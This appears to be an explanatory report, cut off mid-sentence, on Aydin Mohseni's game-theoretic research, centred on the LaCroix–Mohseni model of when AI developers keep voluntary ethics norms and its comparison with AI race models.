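# Aydin Mohseni on cooperation in AI development and the foundations of rational agency

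## Mohseni's training, methods and earlier research

Aydin Mohseni is a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University who builds mathematical models of how groups behave and how agents reason and choose. This report focuses on two parts of that work. The first is a model, written with the philosopher Travis LaCroix, of when AI researchers will keep to voluntary ethical norms. The second, much of it done with the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, is about how to represent a rational agent. Both use tools that Mohseni first applied to older problems about the evolution of behaviour and the reliability of science.

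Mohseni took a master's degree in logic, computation and methodology at Carnegie Mellon in 2015 and a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, in 2021, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). Kevin Zollman, known for models of how scientists learn from one another, supervised his master's, and Simon Huttegger and Cailin O'Connor supervised his doctorate. He then spent a postdoctoral year at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, followed by a senior fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania. He is now an assistant professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, and the university's *Aydin Mohseni* lists him as a member of its Institute for Complex Social Dynamics and of the center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI.

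### Games, equilibrium and imitation

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Kaznatcheev (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory and cognition*, lays out, each of two players can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first):

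| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting saves a player the cost of 1. So both defect and get nothing, though each could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A situation is a social dilemma if each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In their paper, Mohseni and LaCroix treat AI ethics as a social dilemma.

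Evolutionary game theory does without the calculating players. It starts from a large population whose members meet at random, each with a fixed strategy, and lets the strategies that earn more spread by inheritance or imitation. The standard equation, the replicator dynamics, gives the growth of strategy *i* as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where xᵢ is the strategy's share of the population, uᵢ its average payoff and ū the average payoff of everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector 3x. The gap is 1 at every value of x, so cooperators die out. The population ends up where two calculating players would, and nobody has calculated anything.

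### Does evolution lead players to equilibrium?

Imitation and reasoning do not always agree in this way. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay that Mohseni posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 January 2025, writing as "we", examines how far the agreement extends. The "high road" to equilibrium assumes players who are perfectly rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and all know this about one another, know that they know it, and so on. Few real decision-makers meet these conditions even approximately. The "low road" assumes only trial, error and imitation. John Nash sketched it in 1950, when he suggested that players need not understand the whole game if they can gather experience of which strategies succeed.

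The essay tests the low road on small games. In one of them, strategy B earns 1 against another B and 0 against A, while A always earns 0. Everyone playing A is a Nash equilibrium, since a single player who switches to B gains nothing. But if a small group plays B, its members will sometimes meet one another and earn 1 each. B then spreads and takes over, so no population would stay at this Nash equilibrium for long.

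Counting only strict equilibria, where any switch brings a loss, would exclude too much, as the Hawk–Dove game shows. Two Hawks fight and get −1 each, two Doves share and get 1 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. If a share h of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 2 − 3h and a Dove 1 − h. These are equal at h = ½. Hawks do worse than Doves and decline when h is above ½, and do better and increase when it is below, so the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. Both strategies earn the same there, so switching brings no loss and the equilibrium is not strict, even though it is the only outcome that actually occurs.

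Biologists have a concept that gets both games right, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. Write u(s, t) for the payoff of playing s against t. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if no mutant t does better against s than s does against itself, and if, wherever a mutant does equally well, u(s, t) is greater than u(t, t). This fails too once a game has three or more strategies. In some versions of rock–paper–scissors the population circles for ever, as the three male types of the side-blotched lizard do in nature. Other games have a stable mixture that populations spiral into although it does not meet the definition. (The essay's example of this last case, sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one. With two versions of a gene the population has a single variable, which can rise or fall but cannot spiral.)

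A commenter below the essay asked whether its argument bears on rationality itself or only on what limited creatures happen to do. The reply conceded that the failure of simple learners to reach equilibrium does not show that ideally rational players would fail to reach it, or that they should not. It cited a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that rational players who learn by Bayes' rule converge to Nash play in repeated games if their prior beliefs agree on what is possible, and a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young describing games in which that condition cannot hold. The concession considerably narrows the essay, leaving the claim that predicting what a population will do requires studying the process as well as its resting points.

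### When two models of evolution disagree

That advice doesn't specify which process to study, and Mohseni had already found that two standard ones seem to give opposite answers for the same game. The result appeared in *Stochastic Stability and Disagreements between Dynamics* (2019) and again in a chapter of his dissertation, *Essays on the Epistemology of Science* (2021). Suppose strategy A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, while strategy B earns 2 against A and 1 against B. As in Hawk–Dove, each strategy does best against the other. Under the replicator dynamics, any population that contains both strategies moves to two-thirds A and one-third B, where both earn 5/3.

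The replicator dynamics describe an infinite population in which chance plays no role. The Moran process includes chance and describes a population of fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and one individual drawn at random dies. Without mutation, a strategy that disappears can never return, so eventually everyone uses the same strategy. With mutation, the population keeps changing, so researchers study its stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run.

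That distribution is hard to work out for complicated games, so theorists commonly use stochastic stability analysis as a shortcut. They let the mutation rate shrink towards zero and find the states in which the population still spends a positive share of its time. In this game, the only such state is a population made up entirely of A. The textbook explanation of the conflict is that the replicator dynamics describe the short and medium run and the Moran process describes the long run.

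Mohseni argues that the shortcut is at fault. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the process behaves more like one without mutation, in which only uniform populations last, so the method cannot produce a mixture, whatever the payoffs. Mohseni computed the stationary distribution directly for 100 individuals, a mutation rate of 1 percent and fairly weak selection. The distribution peaks at 67 A-players, almost exactly the replicator prediction.

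There is a general condition behind the example. Let η be the mutation rate. With selection switched off, the stationary distribution is flat when η(N + 2) equals 1. Above that value it bulges in the middle, and below it the mass piles up at the two uniform ends. Mohseni proved that whenever η(N + 2) exceeds 1, a game of this type has its long-run peak at a mixed population, and that stronger selection draws the distribution towards the equilibrium mixture. (The proof needs η below one half and a population large enough for the game to keep its character.)

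A peak is a weaker result than it may sound, because the distribution is nearly flat just above the threshold when there is little selection. The theory of stochastic stability correctly describes a limit, but people go wrong when they apply it to populations far from that limit. Bacteria are often very far from it, and Mohseni estimates η(N + 2) at around 20,000 for *E. coli*. For human genes in bands of 50 to 150 hunter-gatherers, the value is well below the threshold of 1. For culture, η is the rate at which people miscopy one another, and Mohseni says a group of 100 needs a rate of just over 10 percent to reach the threshold. His formula gives 1/102, a little under 1 percent, which makes the case for lasting cultural diversity stronger than he claims.

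### Conformity on networks

"Truth and Conformity on Networks" (2020), written with Cole Williams, turns from strategies to opinions. One of two claims is true. At each turn a randomly chosen agent receives some private evidence, updates by Bayes' rule and publicly declares for one claim; everyone hears the declaration and updates in turn. The agent's payoff for declaring a claim x is

αP(x) + (1 − α)N(x),

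where P(x) is the agent's own probability that x is true, N(x) is the share of the agent's neighbours who currently declare x, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about truth as against fitting in. Listeners can see what the speaker's neighbours have declared, but they do not know the speaker's α.

This makes some declarations much more informative than others. An agent who is 70 percent sure of a claim that every neighbour rejects will declare it only if α is above 5/7, so listeners can infer that the agent has strong evidence and cares strongly about truth. Such dissent is rare, though, and on average listeners learn most from agents whose neighbours are evenly split, because the social pressures then cancel and the agents say what they believe.

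Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents on several networks, with 10,000 runs of 100 turns for each setting. The ring, where everyone has two neighbours, produced the most accurate beliefs. The complete network, where everyone is tied to everyone, came next, and the star, where everyone is tied only to one central agent, produced the least accurate. The split-neighbour effect explains this order. Nearly everyone in a star has only one neighbour, so the effect cannot occur for them. In a ring close to consensus, one dissenter is enough to free the agents on either side, because their neighbours are then split. Groups on every network eventually reach the truth if evidence can be arbitrarily strong and some agents care almost only about truth, so the differences concern how accurate a group's beliefs are before then.

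The ring's advantage depends a good deal on the assumption that every declaration reaches everyone. The network therefore carries social pressure but no information, and the group loses nothing when ties are cut. In most real communities people also get information through their ties, so the paper is right to present its practical suggestion, sparser and less centralised networks, as a conjecture.

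### Reforms that backfire

Scientists also respond to pressures other than the search for truth, especially the pressure to publish. Many findings in psychology and medicine could not be reproduced when other researchers repeated the studies, and reformers have called for stricter standards. In a 2025 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Mohseni described an "interventional Simpson's paradox", in which a reform that makes each study more reliable can make a field's results less reliable once the whole field adopts it. The name adapts Simpson's paradox, a statistical puzzle in which an association found in a whole population can disappear or reverse within its subgroups (*Simpson's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

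The dissertation contains a model that works this way. Its subject is HARKing, "hypothesizing after results are known": looking at the data first and then presenting whatever turned out significant as if one had predicted it. Mohseni measures reliability by the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false. Let π be the share of true hypotheses among those a researcher tests, α now the significance threshold (the chance that a false hypothesis passes) and 1 − β the power (the chance that a true one passes). The false discovery rate is then

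1 / [1 + (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − β) / α)].

The formula does not depend on when the researcher chose the hypothesis. HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) does harm only if hypotheses chosen afterwards are less often true than those chosen in advance, as is usually the case when researchers know their field.

In 2018 more than fifty methodologists proposed lowering the usual threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005. If researchers test their best hypothesis first and search the others for a significant result only when it fails, more good hypotheses would fail under the stricter threshold, and more researchers would go on to search the others.

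In this invented example, which is not Mohseni's, 900 of 1,000 research teams have a true main hypothesis. Only 1 percent of the teams' fallback hypotheses are true, but each team has so many that one always passes. With the same sample sizes, power is 80 percent at the old threshold and about 50 percent at the new one.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses reported | 725, of which 5 false (0.7%) | 450, of which fewer than 1 false (0.1%) |
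| Fallback hypotheses reported | 275, of which 237 false (86%) | 550, of which 273 false (50%) |
| All findings | 1,000, of which 242 false (24%) | 1,000, of which 274 false (27%) |

Both kinds of finding become more trustworthy, but the literature as a whole becomes less so because twice as many papers now report the less trustworthy kind. This reversal is sensitive to the share of fallback hypotheses that are true. If that share were one in ten instead of one in a hundred, the overall rate of false findings would fall from about 10 percent to 5, and the reform would do what its supporters hope. The argument is therefore a reason to find out how often researchers fish for significant results and how few fallback hypotheses are true before adopting stricter thresholds, rather than a general reason to reject them. Mohseni himself treats the matter as an empirical question.

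The argument of *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, which Mohseni posted on 18 March 2025, also depends on the choice of hypotheses. The post draws on a paper by Herrmann, Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian. It treats a discipline as a set of prediction tasks and assumes that people judge it by its most impressive success. A physicist who cannot predict the motion of single gas particles can study temperature and pressure instead, but an education researcher has to answer the question officials ask, such as how much students will earn. A field with more freedom tries more tasks, and the easiest of many tasks tends to be easier than the easiest of a few. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the difficulty of the easiest task averages 1/11 for ten tasks and 1/101 for a hundred. The post calls this the Rigid Demands hypothesis. It depends on judging fields by their best result, because the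 number of tasks would not affect the average result. A second hypothesis, Fruit in the Hand, is that evolution has already equipped people to make the easy predictions about one another, so social science gets no credit for them. The post gives about even odds that the two hypotheses together explain more than 1 percent of the variation between disciplines, and at most a 1 percent chance that they explain over half.

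## The Tragedy of the AI Commons: the model and what it shows

By 2020, governments, companies and other organisations had published at least 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, many of them with no effective means of enforcement. Keeping to a guideline costs something, since a laboratory may have to take extra precautions or turn down a lucrative project. A laboratory that ignores it saves the expense. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), LaCroix and Mohseni try to work out when people would keep to such guidelines anyway. (The journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2022, according to the curriculum vitae of LaCroix (2026).)

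### The game

The model has a population of 100 individuals, who might stand for researchers, laboratories or states. They meet in random groups of between 1 and 20 members, with the group size denoted N. Everyone starts with an endowment b. Cooperators follow the proposed norm and give up a fraction c of their endowment, while defectors ignore the norm and give up nothing.

A group of N members succeeds if at least n* of them cooperate, where n* is p* × N rounded up and p* is the required fraction of the group. If the group falls short, then with probability r every member, including those who cooperated, loses a fraction m of the endowment. Here r is how likely people think the bad consequences are, and m is how bad they think those consequences would be.

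Let S be 1 if the group succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average payoffs to a cooperator and a defector in the same group are

π_C = b[1 − rm(1 − S)] − cb

π_D = b[1 − rm(1 − S)].

With b = 1, rm = 0.5 and c = 0.10, they come to this:

| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Defector** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Within a group, a defector does better than a cooperator by exactly the cost of cooperating. But one member's choice can determine whether the group reaches its threshold, which moves it from the right-hand column to the left. Suppose a group of five needs three cooperators, and exactly two of the first four members cooperate. The fifth gets 0.9 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. The threshold therefore gives some members a selfish reason to cooperate, which nobody has in a prisoner's dilemma.

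Risk and magnitude affect the payoffs only through their product, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything has the same effect on behaviour as a certain loss of 1 percent. LaCroix and Mohseni note this consequence, and it is a strong assumption for a model of AI risk. It leaves out people who fear ruin more than the expected loss would justify and people who ignore small probabilities.

### How behaviour spreads

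Individuals in the model do not calculate any of this. They copy one another by a rule called the Fermi process. At each step, chance picks one individual and a role model, and the individual adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + exp(λ(π_f − π_r))],

where π_f is the individual's own average payoff, π_r is the role model's, and λ is the intensity of selection. When the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half. The more the role model earns by comparison, the closer it gets to 1, but people sometimes copy a strategy that does worse. LaCroix and Mohseni set λ at 5 and add a mutation rate of 0.10, which stands for experiment and error.

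The authors examine which way imitation pushes the population at each level of cooperation. They also compute the long-run stationary distribution directly, as Mohseni recommended in a 2019 paper on disagreements between dynamics. They find four patterns.

| Stable states | Where the population spends most of its time |
|---|---|
| Universal defection | Near universal defection |
| Universal defection, and a mixture of cooperators and defectors | Near universal defection |
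| Universal defection, and a mixture of cooperators and defectors | Near the mixture |
| Universal cooperation | Near universal cooperation |

The middle rows show why the authors need both calculations. A cooperative mixture can be stable, meaning that small disturbances die away, even if the population is hardly ever in that state. The authors count cooperation as a success only in the last two rows.

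### When cooperation pays

The paper presents its results mainly as maps of these patterns for groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20. A single inequality, which the authors do not state in this form, explains most of what the maps show.

Take one member of a group and suppose that a share x of the population cooperates. If the group would succeed or fail whatever this member does, cooperating achieves nothing and costs cb. It makes a difference only when exactly n* − 1 of the other members cooperate, and then it saves the member an average loss of rmb. Call the chance of this the pivotal probability, q. Since groups form at random,

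q = (N − 1 choose k) × xᵏ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, with k = n* − 1.

The average advantage of cooperating is b(rmq − c), so cooperators earn more than defectors whenever

r × m × q > c.

This example uses the values in the payoff table, with rm = 0.5 and c = 0.10, and assumes that a group succeeds if at least half its members cooperate. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when q is above 0.2. In groups of five, success requires three cooperators, and q = 6x²(1 − x)². If half the population cooperates (x = 0.5), q is 0.375 and the advantage of cooperating is 0.0875. A defector who meets a cooperator then has a 61 percent chance of switching, while a cooperator who meets a defector has a 39 percent chance.

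Cooperation declines when fewer than about 24 percent of the population cooperate, because most groups will fail anyway, and when more than about 76 percent do, because most groups will succeed anyway. It spreads between those levels. Imitation therefore moves a population that starts above the 24 percent tipping point toward 76 percent cooperation, where about nine groups in ten reach the threshold. With the paper's values for selection and mutation, the population spends nearly all its time above the tipping point.

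In groups of 20, with the same costs, losses and required fraction as before, ten cooperators are needed. When half the population cooperates, q is only 0.176, and it does not exceed 0.181 at any level of cooperation. So cooperating is never the better choice, and the population drifts towards universal defection.

The same calculation gives the least favourable terms on which cooperation can survive at each group size:

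| Group size | Cooperators needed | Highest pivotal probability | Perceived loss (rm) must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.260 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.181 | 5.5 |

This is why LaCroix and Mohseni find that even a low cost does not guarantee success. If the norm costs 1 percent of the endowment, members of a group of 20 can gain by keeping to it only if they think they would lose more than 5.5 percent on average should the group fail.

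The inequality also implies that the four patterns are not a complete list. In groups of two where one cooperator is enough, a lone cooperator among defectors always gains, so universal defection is unstable. With the values above, the only stable state is a mixture with 80 percent cooperating. Universal cooperation can be the only stable state if cooperators give up nothing or if each "group" has one member, but not otherwise.

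The threshold p* has a less simple effect. LaCroix and Mohseni report that the prospects for cooperation are generally better when agreements require a smaller fraction of cooperators. In groups of 20 with the same cost and loss, a threshold of 10 percent allows cooperation to spread once just over 1 percent of the population cooperates. Cooperation then settles near 13 percent of the population, where about three in four groups succeed. At a threshold of 50 percent, cooperators never do better than defectors, as before. At 90 percent they can, but only once about 83 percent of the population already cooperates. A population that begins with mostly defectors could reach that level only by chance, which fits LaCroix and Mohseni's remark that demanding agreements can have a stable cooperative state that a population is vanishingly unlikely to reach.

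### How general is the effect of group size?

The advantage of cooperation tends to fall as groups grow, but it can rise when a group adds a member. The preprint's claim that it falls steadily for every setting of the game is therefore too strong. Suppose the threshold is one half and 80 percent of the population cooperates. The probability that one more cooperator decides the outcome is 0.20 in groups of two, 0.32 in groups of three, 0.10 in groups of four and 0.15 in groups of five. It rises from two to three and from four to five because the number of cooperators needed is rounded up. A group of three, for example, needs two cooperators, which is two-thirds of its members rather than half. When most people cooperate anyway, this higher bar makes one more cooperator likelier to decide the outcome.

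The decision to make the threshold a fraction matters more. A group of five needs three cooperators and a group of 20 needs ten, so dividing a large group into smaller ones always reduces the number of people who have to act together. Some norms do not have proportional thresholds. If success takes three cooperators whatever the size of the group, and 20 percent of the population cooperates, the pivotal probability is 0.04 in groups of three, 0.15 in groups of five, 0.30 in groups of ten and 0.15 again in groups of 20. An intermediate size is then best. The model also assumes that a group's failure harms nobody outside it, so a small group that cooperates is safe even if all the others defect.

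The preprint makes a similar claim about imitation, that the qualitative results do not depend on the intensity of selection or the mutation rate. This is correct for the direction of selection, which depends only on which strategy earns more, but the share of time that the population spends in each state depends on both. If λ is close to zero, people copy one another almost regardless of payoffs. Since the authors define success partly by where the population spends its time, their robustness claim covers less than it appears to.

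### The five morals

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five practical lessons and present them as tentative hypotheses, to be combined with experiments and other evidence. They warn against treating the model as a full account of the problem. They also say they do not mean to dismiss existing guidelines, which they consider laudable and necessary.

Moral 1, to lower the cost of cooperating, follows directly from the inequality. The model contains no rewards or punishments, but adding either would have a similar effect. A fine on defectors, for instance, could be subtracted from c. The authors cite evidence that rewards do better than punishments in similar dilemmas. They also distinguish signing an agreement from carrying it out, and apply this moral to signing. This restricts the moral considerably, because in the game the cost falls on people who follow the norm.

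Moral 2 is that small, decentralised groups may help to sustain cooperation. "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" suggests seeking agreements within single research laboratories or professional organisations before attempting a universal code, on the grounds that people copy what they see succeed and small groups give them more successes to copy. The advice is sound where each group can prevent its own harm and needs only some fraction of its members to cooperate.

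Moral 3 is that voluntary participation may help cooperation spread, because people inclined to cooperate can then find one another. The model doesn't test this, because its groups form at random, but it is a reasonable extrapolation. If cooperators met only cooperators, they would always succeed and earn b(1 − c), while groups of defectors would fail and earn b(1 − rm). Cooperators would therefore do better whenever rm exceeded c, whatever the group size, and the model would give no reason to prefer small groups.

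An experiment at the Japanese research institute RIKEN supports the same conclusion. Rei Akaishi's team had 83 people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of two to six, and players could leave a group or remove uncooperative members. People in the larger groups cooperated more often. Cooperative groups may have grown large because they could attract and keep cooperators, which would make size more a result of cooperation than a cause. However, the power to exclude is the important part, and a voluntary guideline that anyone may sign does not provide it. An organisation can sign the guideline and then ignore it.

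According to Moral 4, it is important to estimate the risks and consequences of non-cooperation accurately. The authors add that overstating them may do less harm than understating them, since failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating when it was unnecessary. These are different pieces of advice. In the model, exaggeration can only help cooperation, because behaviour depends on perceived risk and nobody discovers that a warning was false, but it may not help much. In the groups of 20 above, raising the perceived loss from 0.5 to 0.6 gives cooperators the higher payoff only when between about 43 and 52 percent of the population cooperates. Outside the model, people who find that they have been misled may discount the next warning, and the paper does not estimate the size of this effect.

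Perceived risk raises a further difficulty, because people in the model imitate those with higher payoffs, and these payoffs include expected losses as well as actual ones. But people usually imitate based on results they can see. If the feared harm is rare or far in the future, defectors will look successful for a long time, and observers will copy them unless they already believe the warnings.

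Moral 5 is that combining many proposals may undermine all of them. The argument for this comes from elementary probability, not from the game, which has only one norm. People can be no more likely to keep to a whole package than to its least popular part. If someone had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to each of ten norms, the chance of keeping to all ten would be 35 percent. But that person would keep to nine of them on average, so the argument is strong only if the package is all or nothing. Bundling by itself makes no difference in the model, since combining two norms that each cost c and each prevent an average loss of rm would double both sides of the inequality, provided that the same members were needed for both.

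### The UNESCO Recommendation

LaCroix and Mohseni apply these lessons to a case under way as they wrote. In November 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had voted to begin work on a global standard for the ethics of AI, in the form of a non-binding Recommendation. They saw little reason to expect it to be much more effective than the 84 existing documents. In their terms, a member state would cooperate by ratifying the Recommendation and defect by not ratifying it.

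If UNESCO's 193 member states are treated as a single group in which a majority must cooperate, the pivotal probability is never above 0.058. To cooperate, a state would have to expect to lose more than 17 times as much from failure as from compliance. "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" proposes dividing up the problem, with UNESCO supplying a framework and each state filling in the details, much as Canada divides powers between levels of government. It also advises UNESCO to begin with a few modest, undemanding proposals that states could strengthen later, and it approves of UNESCO's decision to consult both the public and experts from several disciplines.

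Representatives of 102 member states took part in the negotiations of April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer. The member states adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It is broader than the modest start the authors had in mind. Its sections on values and principles are followed by policy areas that include ethical impact assessment and governance.

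UNESCO reports that all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation. This unanimous vote does not count against the paper's prediction, which concerned the document's effectiveness. The vote looks like complete success in the paper's terms, where adoption counts as cooperation, but acclamation is a collective act that demands almost nothing of each state, and no state had to ratify the text individually. Each state faces the harder choice afterwards, when it decides whether to change its laws and practices. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes implementation as voluntary.

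The work since then has followed their federal suggestion fairly closely. UNESCO's tools for putting the Recommendation into practice include a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which countries use to examine how prepared they are to develop and use AI responsibly. Bangladesh's results appeared in November 2025, in UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), and India's followed at a summit in New Delhi, as described in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government can publish an assessment without any laboratory in the country changing what it does, so the assessments can't be used to tell whether the Recommendation has worked better than the guidelines before it.

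## How the model compares with models of an AI race

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni model whether laboratories adhere to norms. No laboratory in the model gains anything by being first, and one that ignores a norm gains only the cost it saves. Much of the worry about AI, however, is that a developer that skips safety work will overtake one that does not. Models of an AI race describe that situation, and they lead to different recommendations from the commons model.

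### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

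A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind whose project succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so in equilibrium

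s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge does harm because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the second team allows. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but when capability matters little and enmity is low, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge.

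Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five ignorant teams in the table from 60 percent to 20 percent, and at e = 0 every team chooses complete safety. So a disaster that hurts everyone produces a race to the bottom only if the teams also mind losing to one another.

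### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use the same kind of imitation process as LaCroix and Mohseni but apply it to a race. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach a prize B, and they earn a smaller benefit b in each round. A safe developer bears a cost c per round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p_r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. If someone discovers its conduct, which happens with probability p_fo in each round, it loses that round's benefit. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies the other's last move.

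In a short race the prize dwarfs everything else. The table gives the row player's payoff per round, in units of B/W, when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 percent risk of a setback:

| | Other safe | Other unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Safety is better for the pair when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours it only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of s = 1.5, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Above that range, developers choose safety without regulation. Han and colleagues think regulation below it would hold back useful innovation.

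In the upper part of the dilemma zone, between 67 and 78 percent, a developer does best to be safe if its rival is safe, so two developers who trusted each other could keep an agreement without penalties. In the rest of the zone, below 67 percent, trust is not enough, because each would gain by cheating even if the other kept the agreement.

Long races can call for the opposite policy. Suppose the benefit is 4 and the cost of safety is 1, as in the paper, and the risk of a setback is 30 percent. If unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, imitation favours safety, and two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Without monitoring, unsafe development takes over, and two unsafe developers earn 1.4 each. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should sometimes be encouraged.

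That conclusion is about developers' welfare, since social welfare in the model is the average payoff of those in the race. A policy that raises this average could still be bad for everybody else. The short-race results also hold in the model when the racers share the damage from a setback, but that version still leaves out the public's welfare.

Two further assumptions strongly affect the results for the short race. The first is that payoffs are averaged per round, so finishing in two-thirds of the time makes the same prize worth 50 percent more. If only the total mattered, two unsafe developers would never do better than two safe ones, and the zone where regulation does harm would disappear. The second is that a safe developer gets nothing when its unsafe rival has a setback. If the safe developer could still go on to win the prize, the dilemma zone in the example would shrink to risks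 between about 58 and 59 percent. The second assumption fits a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone better than it fits a failed product.

More competitors make matters worse here too. With many teams in a short race, at least one is likely to be unsafe and win, so the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which developers choose safety unprompted disappears.

### Measuring the tragedy

A more recent paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), ranks AI against other failures of cooperation. It names five conditions for a "structural tragedy": several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation, and serious obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan rates each condition as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five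 ratings.

The governance of transformative AI gets two ratings of high and three of extreme, for an index of 3,981. Climate change, nuclear security and bank runs each get 1,000. AI's index is about four times as high, though Dasdan describes the difference as orders of magnitude. The factor of four depends on the scale, in which each step up multiplies a rating by ten, a choice Dasdan concedes is somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the rating instead, AI would come out only 1.5 times as high as climate change. Without the scale, the comparison shows only that one author placed AI three steps above climate change in total, across five ratings.

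Dasdan also makes a slip in the figure for today's competition between AI developers, putting it at about 1,000, similar to climate change, when the ratings given (four high and one extreme) produce 1,585.

The third condition, that defecting is always better for the individual, is a more serious problem. Universal defection follows from it almost by definition, so the paper's central theorem adds little. The important question is whether the condition holds. It fails in a bank run, one of Dasdan's own cases, because a depositor who expects everyone else to stay calm has no reason to withdraw. It also fails in the commons model, where a member whose choice decides the outcome gains by cooperating.

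| | Players | What defection gains | Who bears the harm | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* | Groups of 1 to 20 | The saved cost | The group that failed | Small groups, cheap norms |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | A better chance of winning | Every team | Fewer teams, less enmity |
| Han and colleagues | Usually two developers | Speed and the saved cost | The unsafe developer, or all racers | Regulate only in the dilemma zone |
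| Dasdan | Any number | More than cooperation, by assumption | All the players | Break one of the five conditions |

One could also argue that there is no tragedy, because private and social incentives in AI do not diverge much. A developer whose product does damage loses customers and faces lawsuits, and its staff live in the same world as everyone else. Among the race models, this view holds in Armstrong and colleagues' game when enmity is zero, and in Han and colleagues' when the risk of a setback is high enough.

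The view is most convincing for harms that appear quickly and that people can trace to a product. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it does.

### When one failure harms everyone

The table also points to the main objection to LaCroix and Mohseni's advice to start with small groups. The advice assumes that a group's failure harms nobody outside it. That may be true of a norm whose breach mostly damages a laboratory's own work, but not of an AI system that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon.

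A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let φ be the share of the expected loss that falls on the group that failed, and suppose that the rest falls on the whole population equally. The part that everyone bears lowers the payoffs of cooperators and defectors alike, so it has no effect on whom people imitate. Cooperators then earn more only if

φ × r × m × q > c,

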